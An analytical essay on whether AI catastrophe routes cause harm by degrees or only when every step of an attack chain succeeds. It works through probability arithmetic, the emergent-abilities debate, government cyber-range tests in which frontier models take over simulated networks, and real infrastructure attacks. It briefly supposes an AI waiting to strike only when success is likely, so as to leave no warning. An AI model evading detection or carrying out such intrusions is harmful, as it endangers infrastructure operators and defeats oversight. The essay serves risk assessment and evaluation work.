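# Which routes to AI catastrophe cause harm by degrees, and which only when every step succeeds

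## What makes an outcome graded or all-or-nothing

Researchers describe several routes from artificial intelligence (AI) to catastrophe. People could use AI systems to attack power grids and other infrastructure, make biological weapons, sway the opinions of millions of voters or seize control of a state. AI systems could take control from humans outright, or humans could lose their influence slowly by handing over one kind of decision after another. All of these routes become more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, but in different ways. On some, every gain in capability adds a little harm. On others, an attempt must get through a whole series of steps before it does any damage, and most attempts fail along the way, so very little happens for a long time.

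Shoplifting has a *graded outcome*, meaning that partial success causes partial harm, so harm rises with the thief's capability. A shoplifter who loses his nerve halfway round the shop still leaves with half of what he came for. Safe-cracking has an *all-or-nothing outcome*, meaning that an attempt causes little or no harm of the relevant kind unless every required step succeeds. A burglar who has worked out nine digits of a safe's ten-digit combination gets nothing from it. He may do other harm, such as breaking a window or frightening the owner, but the relevant harm here is the loss of what is in the safe.

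Graded harms give people more warning than all-or-nothing ones. A shopkeeper can count small thefts and watch the losses grow. The owner of a safe loses nothing until burglars open it, and she can infer very little from the years without a loss about how good the burglars have become.

### Three relations between capability and harm

An AI system's capability affects harm through three relations. Capability changes the chance of success at a single step, such as finding a flaw in a program. Success at the steps determines whether the whole attempt succeeds, and a successful attempt causes some amount of harm. Each relation can be smooth or sharp regardless of the others, but people often treat evidence about one as if it settled another.

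A steady gain in ability can produce a sharp gain in success, even when a task has only one step. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model in training to an athlete who wants to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for most of that time, then climbs quickly once her usual jump comes close to a metre.

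An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, just as the safe opens only if all ten digits are correct. The arithmetic for such attempts comes next.

The harm may have a *threshold*, a level of success beyond which it changes in kind or size. A candidate with 49% of a two-way vote does not get 49% of the office. An infection dies out if each patient infects slightly fewer than one other person on average, and keeps spreading if each infects slightly more. The harm then changes sharply at the threshold, even if every step toward it is easy and every bit of progress counts. Requiring many steps can also make an outcome sharp, but for a separate reason, so a route to catastrophe can have many steps, a threshold in the harm, both or neither.

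### The arithmetic of a chain

An *attack chain* is the ordered list of steps that an attempt must complete to cause the intended harm. An *AND-gate* is a point in a chain where all the listed conditions must hold, so that their conditional probabilities multiply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose danger thresholds that all AI companies would share, and they calculate the chance of *end-to-end success* (the completion of every step in one attempt) as

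P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where pᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds given that all the steps before it have succeeded. With that condition the product is exact, however closely the steps depend on one another, because it is simply the chain rule of probability. Without the condition the product can go badly wrong. Suppose that ten steps all draw on one skill, and that nine burglars in ten have it. Each step taken alone has a success rate of 90%, and so does the whole chain, because anyone who passes the opening step passes all the others. Multiplying ten nineties would give 35%.

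In the simplest case there are k steps, each with the same conditional probability p, and no second tries. End-to-end success is then pᵏ. The attempt gets through at least i steps with probability pⁱ, so the mean number of steps completed before the first failure is

p + p² + … + pᵏ = p(1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p)

For a chain of ten steps the two quantities come out as follows.

| Chance of success at each step | Mean steps completed, out of 10 | End-to-end success |
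|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 5.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 90% |

Both result columns describe the same attempts. As the chance of success at each step rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the mean number of steps completed slightly more than triples, while end-to-end success becomes about 21 times as likely. Harm would rise with the mean number of steps completed if each step did its own share of damage, but with the end-to-end success rate if only the finished chain did damage.

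The curve of pᵏ is steep in places but continuous everywhere. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about a fiftieth of a percentage point to the success rate of a ten-step chain, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about four points. An all-or-nothing outcome therefore does not by itself make risk jump at some critical level of capability, though people often assume it does. Observed results can still jump, because companies release models one at a time, with a gap in capability between each and the next, and because testers run few trials. If the true success rate is 3%, a test of ten attempts will record no successes about three times in four.

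The formula also gives the length of chain an agent can manage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived that the longest task a model can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy at each step. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows a chain of 69 steps, and 99.9% allows 693. A tester who scored single steps would barely notice this improvement, even though it makes the longest manageable chain ten times as long.

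This derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that any single error makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from constant accuracy. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running sum as new words came in, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and making the models larger did not remove this effect. Models that reason at length before answering did not show it. An estimate of the chance of completing a chain of steps can therefore be too high if it is based on accuracy at the first step, and the size of the error depends on the kind of model.

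Evidence from realistic software tasks is harder to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task, which is the continuous form of pᵏ. On this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had found that it was between a sixth and a quarter of that length. Real success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than they would if the failure rate were constant.

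Ord concluded in 2026 that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves cannot establish this. If some tasks are easy for their length and others hard, and an agent fails at a constant rate within each, the average over all of them has the same gentle slope. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results were evidence against a falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In a newer release, the answer depended on how the human times had been obtained. The question remains open, but in either case averaging over different chains produces a gentler curve than the individual chains have. A gentle curve averaged over many targets is therefore compatible with a steep curve for any one of them.

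### Bottlenecks, alternative routes and second tries

The steps in real chains are not equally likely to succeed. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 2% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or 1.3%, of the time. The fifth step is the *bottleneck step*, the required step least likely to succeed, and the chain can be no more likely to succeed than that step. Making the other four steps certain would raise the total only to 2%, while raising the bottleneck alone to 20% would raise it to 13%.

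In a product, doubling any factor doubles the total, but a step with a low chance of success has more room to improve. A step at 90% can improve by a ninth at most, whereas a step at 2% can improve fiftyfold. The same holds for *uplift*, which is how much AI help improves a person's chance of success compared with the same person working without it. Modest uplift at the bottleneck can change the total a great deal, whereas even large uplift at steps that were already easy changes it little. Once the bottleneck is gone, another step becomes the limit.

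Some points in a chain offer a choice. A burglar can come through the door or the window, and an intruder can enter a computer network with a stolen password or through a flaw in its software. Such a point is an *OR-gate*, where any one of several routes is enough. If route r succeeds with probability pᵣ, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵣ)

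that is, one minus the chance that all of them fail. Suppose that the 2% bottleneck turns out to have five such routes, each with a 2% chance. The step then succeeds 9.6% of the time, and the chain as a whole goes from 1.3% to 6.3%. Anterola and colleagues draw the practical lesson that an analyst who collapses a choice of routes into one small number understates the chance of success. The opposite error is just as easy. If a single defence stops all five routes, they are not independent and the formula gives far too high a figure.

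Second tries work like extra routes and can greatly raise the chance of success. In the ten-step chain with p at 0.70, suppose that the attacker may repeat each failed step once, with the same chance as before. Each step now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, and end-to-end success rises from 3% to 39%. Much of the steepness of an all-or-nothing outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker can try again after a failure. A burglar who can keep guessing each digit of a code is much more likely to get in than one whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

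Repeating the whole attempt also helps, in principle. Twenty independent attempts at 3% each give a 46% chance of at least one success. But attempts by the same agent on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian, whose count Zhao cites, looked at sets of repeated runs in data from METR (the organisation whose task lengths Kwa and colleagues reported). They found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets, where independence would predict about 60%. An agent that has failed at a task several times may be unable to do it, in which case another twenty attempts will add little to the chance of success.

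### Expected harm

The probability of success is only one part of what a society has at stake. Anterola and colleagues define *expected harm* as

N × P × h

the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Suppose that burglars make 1,000 attempts a year on ten-step safes, with $10,000 in each. At 0.70 per step about 28 safes open and the year's loss is some $280,000. At 0.90 per step about 349 open and the loss is about $3.5 million. AI help could raise any of the terms: more people might try, each might succeed more often, or each success might do more damage. Only P carries the steep arithmetic of the chain. Twice as many attempts simply means twice the expected harm, even where each attempt on its own is all-or-nothing.

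Total harm from many attempts is smoother than harm from any single attempt. One burglar trying to open a safe gets everything or nothing, but a thousand burglars with a 3% chance each will open between 20 and 40 safes in most years. Because some safes are easier than others, the total also starts to rise long before burglars can open the best ones. When attempts are rare and a single success would be enormous, this smoothing disappears, and expected harm is an average over many years with little harm and one year with a great deal.

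### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, AI researchers have argued over whether language models gain abilities suddenly. The dispute matters for every route to catastrophe, because if dangerous abilities appeared without warning, even a graded outcome could surprise people. It is also where people have most often confused how capability, steps and harm relate to each other.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collected dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic (adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit ones), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. At about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters, the score jumped well above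 chance. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. These jumps were worrying because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models suddenly becoming able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain scale.

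Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or digits. Suppose that the chance p of getting any one token right rises smoothly towards one as the model grows. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, just as a chain succeeds only if every step does, so the expected score for an answer of k tokens is roughly pᵏ. This stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is about k(1 − p), so a score that counts them improves smoothly throughout.

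They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the jump disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, scored above chance even under exact match. Earlier tests had been too small to detect such low rates of success. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had listed as emergent appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and none otherwise. The multiple-choice grade resembles the hurdle more than the safe, because a small shift in probability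 can move the model from no credit to full credit.

For the arithmetic tasks this is strong evidence, because the researchers could rerun the models and change only the scoring. Their formula is an approximation, as they acknowledge, because the tokens of an answer are not independent. Wei and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, had already warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues respond to that objection with their multiple-choice argument.

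The counter-reply is that for some tasks only the complete answer counts. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. CSET agrees that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice, and adds that researchers devised the smooth scores only after they had seen the jumps. It was not yet clear whether anyone could have used the smooth scores to predict a jump in advance. In Nautilus, the computer scientist Tianshi Li says the work of Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain which scores will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Windows on Theory argues that many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, require a series of things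 to go right, and that people may not know how to break such a task into simple, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

This resolves much of the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a score that jumps suddenly can hide steady progress, and Wei was right that such a score is sometimes the correct one. For example, a safe opens only on the exact combination. Giving a burglar nine-tenths of a point for getting nine of ten digits right measures the burglar's progress but not the loss, which is zero until the safe opens.

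Later work on the remaining factual question, about capability itself, has moved some way back towards Wei. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an experiment by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a particular value, and the tipping point remained when they used continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary growth. Those models are small, so the result may not carry over to large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, concludes that the choice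 of score explains some of the reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions within single training runs, both in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. The survey also describes controlled experiments in which many components of a network changed gradually but their combined effect changed sharply. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

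Whether a model's abilities improve smoothly or in leaps doesn't determine whether the harm is graded or all-or-nothing. Safe-cracking would still be all-or-nothing even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right that abilities improve smoothly, and this held for every ability a model has. If abilities arrived in leaps instead, losses from shoplifting might rise abruptly after a leap, but the harm would still be graded because a half-finished theft would still cost half as much.

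Andrew Ng passes over this gap in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter to readers about the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues. He uses a ten-digit combination lock to show how gradual improvement can look like a jump. He then infers that the ability to use AI in harmful applications will also grow gradually, and that careful monitoring will leave plenty of time to spot problems. The lock is a poor example for that conclusion because the owner loses nothing until all ten digits are right, however gradually the number of correct digits grows. Ng's advice to monitor is still partly right. Because pᵏ is continuous, someone who measures success digit by digit can see burglars improving while they still rarely open the lock. But this requires knowing what the digits are and having a way to test each one, and Windows on Theory doubts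 that this is possible for complex tasks.

### What an attempt that stops halfway does

An outcome is graded if an attempt that stops halfway does about half the harm, and all-or-nothing if such an attempt does almost none.

In this test, an attempt can get "halfway" by stopping after half of its steps or by completing every step at half the intended scale. A burglar who opens five safes out of ten has completed every step five times and taken half of what he wanted, even though each safe was all-or-nothing. So whether an outcome is graded or all-or-nothing depends on what counts as one attempt, and the answer may differ between a single operation and a campaign of many.

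A failed attempt can change the odds of later ones. A burglar who has worked out nine of a safe's ten digits has taken nothing, but he may come back tomorrow and need only the tenth. Progress accumulates across such attempts, so the low odds of success on a single night are a poor guide to the odds over a year. Failure can also help the defender, since an owner who finds scratches on the dial will change the combination. Both effects depend on visible failures. An AI system able to choose its moment might wait until it expected to succeed, leaving few failed attempts for anyone to learn from.

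## Cyberattacks on infrastructure

A utility keeps its email, accounts and customer records on an office network, and runs its pumps, valves and generators through separate *control systems*. An attacker who wants to black out a town often has to break into the office network first, then take several more steps to gain command of the control systems. An attacker who stops partway has not sabotaged the equipment, but may still have stolen customer records or alarmed the company so much that it shuts the plant down itself. An attack on infrastructure is therefore close to all-or-nothing if we count only sabotage of the equipment, but it causes harm by degrees if we also count what an intruder can do along the way.

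### Two simulated networks

Some of the best public measurements of such chains come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which it tests and scores attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps to complete, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

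AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two scores for the same runs on the corporate range, the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average but finished none of its ten runs. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, making it the first model to complete the range. It did not finish the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers there, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

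AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the corporate range in six of ten runs and the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in three of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues list the earlier Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps beside the later version's six completions, as if both came from the same ten runs.

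From Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by about a third, while the share of attempts that completed every step rose from none to three in ten. Tests of separate skills would not have shown how often models still failed to finish the whole attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six self-contained hacking tasks in AISI's collection that AISI thinks would take an expert eight hours or more, yet even its later version failed four times out of ten on the corporate range.

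More models followed within months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American equivalent, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. The strongest US models by then averaged step 28.5, and the two highest completion counts among publicly released models were six and seven runs out of ten.

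### What the average number of steps predicts

If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, the average number of steps completed would determine the completion rate. The two middle columns below are calculated from the averages on these assumptions. None of the evaluators published these figures.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Implied chance of success per step | Predicted completions in 10 runs | Observed completions in 10 runs |
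|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 0.993 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

The model predicts the general pattern correctly. Completions are rare when the average is half the chain and become common as the average nears the end. But every observed count is lower than predicted.

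Ten runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from any single row. If Opus 4.6 had a 22% chance of finishing each run, it would fail all ten about 9% of the time. If the first Mythos Preview had a 46% chance, it would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. So the corporate range alone does not show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better than the earlier one.

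The first three rows are more telling when added together. The three models finished four runs out of thirty, where the equal-step model predicts about nine. If the averages were exact and all the runs independent, a total of four or fewer would come up about one time in fifty. Neither condition holds, because each average comes from the same ten runs as the count beside it, and runs by one model tend to go the same way. The real odds are less extreme than one in fifty. (The last row is weaker evidence still, since the average and the two counts may describe different sets of models.)

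Steps of uneven difficulty would produce a shortfall of this kind if the hard ones come well into the chain. Many runs would then reach a hard step and stop there, raising the average without adding completions. At one extreme, every run completes exactly 22 steps and none finishes. At the other, every run either fails at the very start or completes all 32 steps, so an average of 22 means that 22 runs in 32, or 69%, finish. An average of 22 is therefore compatible with any completion rate from zero to 69%, including the equal-step figure of 46%.

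The data show signs of such a hard step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex also averaged about 11 steps. Three models from three companies would be unlikely to stop at the same place if every step were equally hard. Anterola and colleagues report that Folkerts and colleagues, who described the range in March 2026, had identified two bottlenecks: moving from one machine to the next and getting data out of the network. AISI is more cautious about what a stall means, since a model may lack the skill for a particular step or may be losing track of a long task, and the number of steps completed would be the same either way.

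Some evaluators now build unevenness into their measure of difficulty. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* to score a simulated attack with n steps as

o/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where sᵢ is the difficulty of step i for a human, roughly on a scale from 0 to 10, and o is the difficulty of planning the whole operation. The exponentials make the hardest step count for most. Leaving planning aside, ten steps of difficulty 3 score 5.3. If one of them rises to 6, the score rises to 6.4, and the nine easier steps together account for only 0.4 of that. The whole can never score lower than its hardest step, just as a chain can never be more likely to succeed than its bottleneck.

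The gap between partial and full success also appears in a much shorter task. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, all of it from credit for intermediate stages. It reached the last and most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code they choose, in none of 41 cases, while the leading models reached it in about 20.

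The equal-step model also leaves out retries. On the range, an AI can retry after a failure until its token budget runs out, so how far it gets depends partly on how many tokens the evaluators allow. A completion rate of zero may mean only that the budget was too small. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in several other fields, and argue that a score means little unless the evaluators state the budget and rules behind it.

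An attacker can afford many failures because each attempt costs little. A full run on the corporate range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, which got less far. The attacker may not have to start from the beginning each time, either. When the research organisation RAND tested AI agents on hacking exercises, one model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that an organisation that only half cleans up after an intrusion may make the next one faster and cheaper. However, real defenders may notice the failed attempts, whereas nobody was monitoring these two ranges.

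### Networks with defences

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier than real targets. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. No defenders are watching, no security software blocks it, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also built in a sequence of weaknesses that leads to the goal, which a real network may not have.

Each of these conditions removes a factor from the product. Suppose a model finishes the range 60% of the time, would get into a real company's network half the time, and at each of the 32 steps faces a 2% chance that somebody notices and removes it. Its chance of complete success then falls from 60% to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model can usually finish an undefended range and still succeed much less often against a real network. The difference is not enormous unless the defenders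 are good.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security and no planted route to the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models had to do original security research and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

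GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt in this test, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every one. The underlying skill may still have improved gradually, because the test included no model between the two that could have scored somewhere in the middle. The cause hardly matters to defenders, since a company that felt safe because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed would have been wrong about the next model either way.

AISI attached many caveats to this result. The models ran with their safeguards off. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI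 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models' abilities. Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance.

Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A model that fails against every well-run company may succeed against thousands of badly run ones. So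 although an attack on any one company is close to all-or-nothing, the number of companies a model can break into grows steadily with its skill.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that evading detection may now be the most important step in an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other steps have become easy and evasion has not, rapid progress on those steps helps an attacker little on a monitored network but a great deal on an unmonitored one. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful tests must now include defenders who detect and counter the attack, although such tests are far more expensive to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

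### What a successful attack does

Attacks on infrastructure have caused much disruption, most of it local or short. In December 2015 and again in December 2016, attackers reached the systems that control Ukraine's grid and cut off electricity in parts of the country. Engineers restored the supply within hours both times, partly by operating equipment by hand. Every step of the attacks had succeeded, but the amount of harm still depended on how quickly people could restore power.

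The same is true of smaller cases. In January 2024, intruders took over a control screen at a water utility in Muleshoe, Texas, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's newsletter article *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on US agencies' reports. In 2023, attackers reached the controller of a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. In 2026, a cyberattack stopped a small British power plant for four days, the first confirmed case of its kind in the country. DCOD's *Royaume-Uni : une cyberattaque stoppe une centrale 4 jours* (2026) links the attack to hackers with ties to the Iranian government and reports that it never threatened the national electricity supply.

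This last detail points to a threshold in the harm. A grid keeps spare generating capacity, so it can lose one small plant without cutting anyone off, but customers would start to lose power if it lost more plants than that capacity could replace. Duration matters in the same way. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can cope with a two-day blackout but not a two-week one. Each further success by the attackers adds some harm up to these limits, and can add much more beyond them. DCOD reports that the British government puts the probability of a large cyberattack on the country's infrastructure at between 5% and 25%.

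Attackers can also cause an outage without touching any control equipment. In May 2021 criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and drivers queued at petrol stations that were running out of fuel. In an earlier case, from February 2020, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) reached the screens that staff at a US gas company used to watch their equipment. Hammer reports that the controllers were untouched and the operator never lost control, but the company halted operations anyway. Both attacks led to shutdowns even though they stopped well short of commanding the machinery and would have scored only partial progress on a test range. The harm from an unfinished attack therefore depends partly on whether the company can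 keep running when it no longer trusts its own computers.

Cyberattacks can also harm people the attackers did not mean to attack. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. It disabled computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and port terminals in several countries had to stop work. Its effects came from the number of organisations that shared the same weakness and the same connections, and had little to do with how many steps the attackers completed against any one victim.

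The losses from the thousand burglars were fairly smooth only because their attempts were independent. If a thousand targets use the same device, they may all fail on the same night. In October 2026 hackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets. Some units heated up to 50°C, food spoiled, and several shops reported fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that nobody has confirmed any use of AI in this attack. Each shop's loss was modest, and the total harm grew with the number of shops hit, but it came all at once, without smaller attacks beforehand that might have served as a warning.

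Attacks on some infrastructure need only a short chain of steps. Many industrial controllers are connected directly to the internet with poor protection, and an attacker who finds one can skip the office network. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated programs against one widely used type of controller in the energy, water and farming industries. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*, the agencies called this "an active threat" and said that AI had greatly reduced the skill and time the attackers needed. The chance of completing a short chain rises more gradually with an attacker's skill than the chance of completing a long one, and AI help increases the number of people who can attempt it.

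AI's effect on outages is harder to establish. A wave of attacks on American water systems began in July 2026. DCOD counts more than thirty sites in twelve states, with flooding, low pressure and advice to boil water, while TechRadar describes an attack on 30 community systems in Minnesota. Both mention the warning about AI-generated programs, but neither shows that AI caused any of the outages.

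The best-documented case of AI help ended before it reached the equipment. During 2025 and 2026, an unidentified intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government bodies, including the water utility that serves Monterrey. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, which draws on an analysis by the security company Dragos, reports that the intruder got into the utility's office systems. Claude identified a machine that led towards the control systems and tried to find a way through, but failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems. The AI models invented no new methods, but they made known ones much faster to use. The first version of Mythos Preview had stalled at a similar point on Cooling Tower, on the office side of the boundary between office and control systems.

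Attacks for money provide a larger sample. Cyber extortion cases tracked by the company Orange Cyberdefense rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, and to about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Times figures relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*. The rise began before AI tools were widespread, and the company had not seen any attack run by AI from beginning to end. Adevărul also reports that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that administrators are rushing out fixes, and that US officials have linked this rush to failures at Microsoft and in American air traffic control. AI's hacking ability can therefore disrupt services even without an attack.

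Nobody has yet used AI to shut down several essential services at once. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI company Elicit, thinks it plausible that AI-powered attacks will target the power grid, banks or water supplies within a year, and advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Tom's Guide notes that this is a prediction, without evidence that such an attack is imminent. The incidents so far support part of his concern, that one weakness can affect hundreds of sites. They provide much less evidence about whether an attacker could keep systems down for two weeks while engineers tried to restore them.

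### Estimates of the added harm

Anterola and colleagues try to estimate, in dollars, how much harm cyberattacks would add if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords and the like) to strategic attacks on a whole country. For each kind, they calculate the expected harm from the extra attempts. Three of the ten kinds show the range of results.

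| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover at large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |

The total is $67.90 billion. About 73% of it, or $49.65 billion, comes from ordinary high-volume crime: phishing, fraudulent business emails, common malicious software, and ransomware against small firms. Attacks on infrastructure account for about 0.01% of the total.

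If this is roughly right, most of the added harm from AI hacking builds by degrees and doesn't require any model to complete a long chain of steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never finished the corporate range would still add $49.9 billion in losses. Raising the completion rate from zero to six in ten adds only another $18 billion. A government that watched only for the first full completion would miss nearly three quarters of these losses.

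But the authors say plainly that the inputs are their own guesses. They chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the large share of ordinary crime as "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". The 73% figure therefore follows from plausible assumptions and is not evidence that they are true.

They also count no benefit from defensive AI. This omission matters most for ordinary crime, where they judge defenders' tools to be most mature. If those tools prevented half of the added harm from ordinary crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18.25 billion would remain. The split between graded and chain-like harm therefore depends heavily on how well spam filters and fraud detection keep up with attacks.

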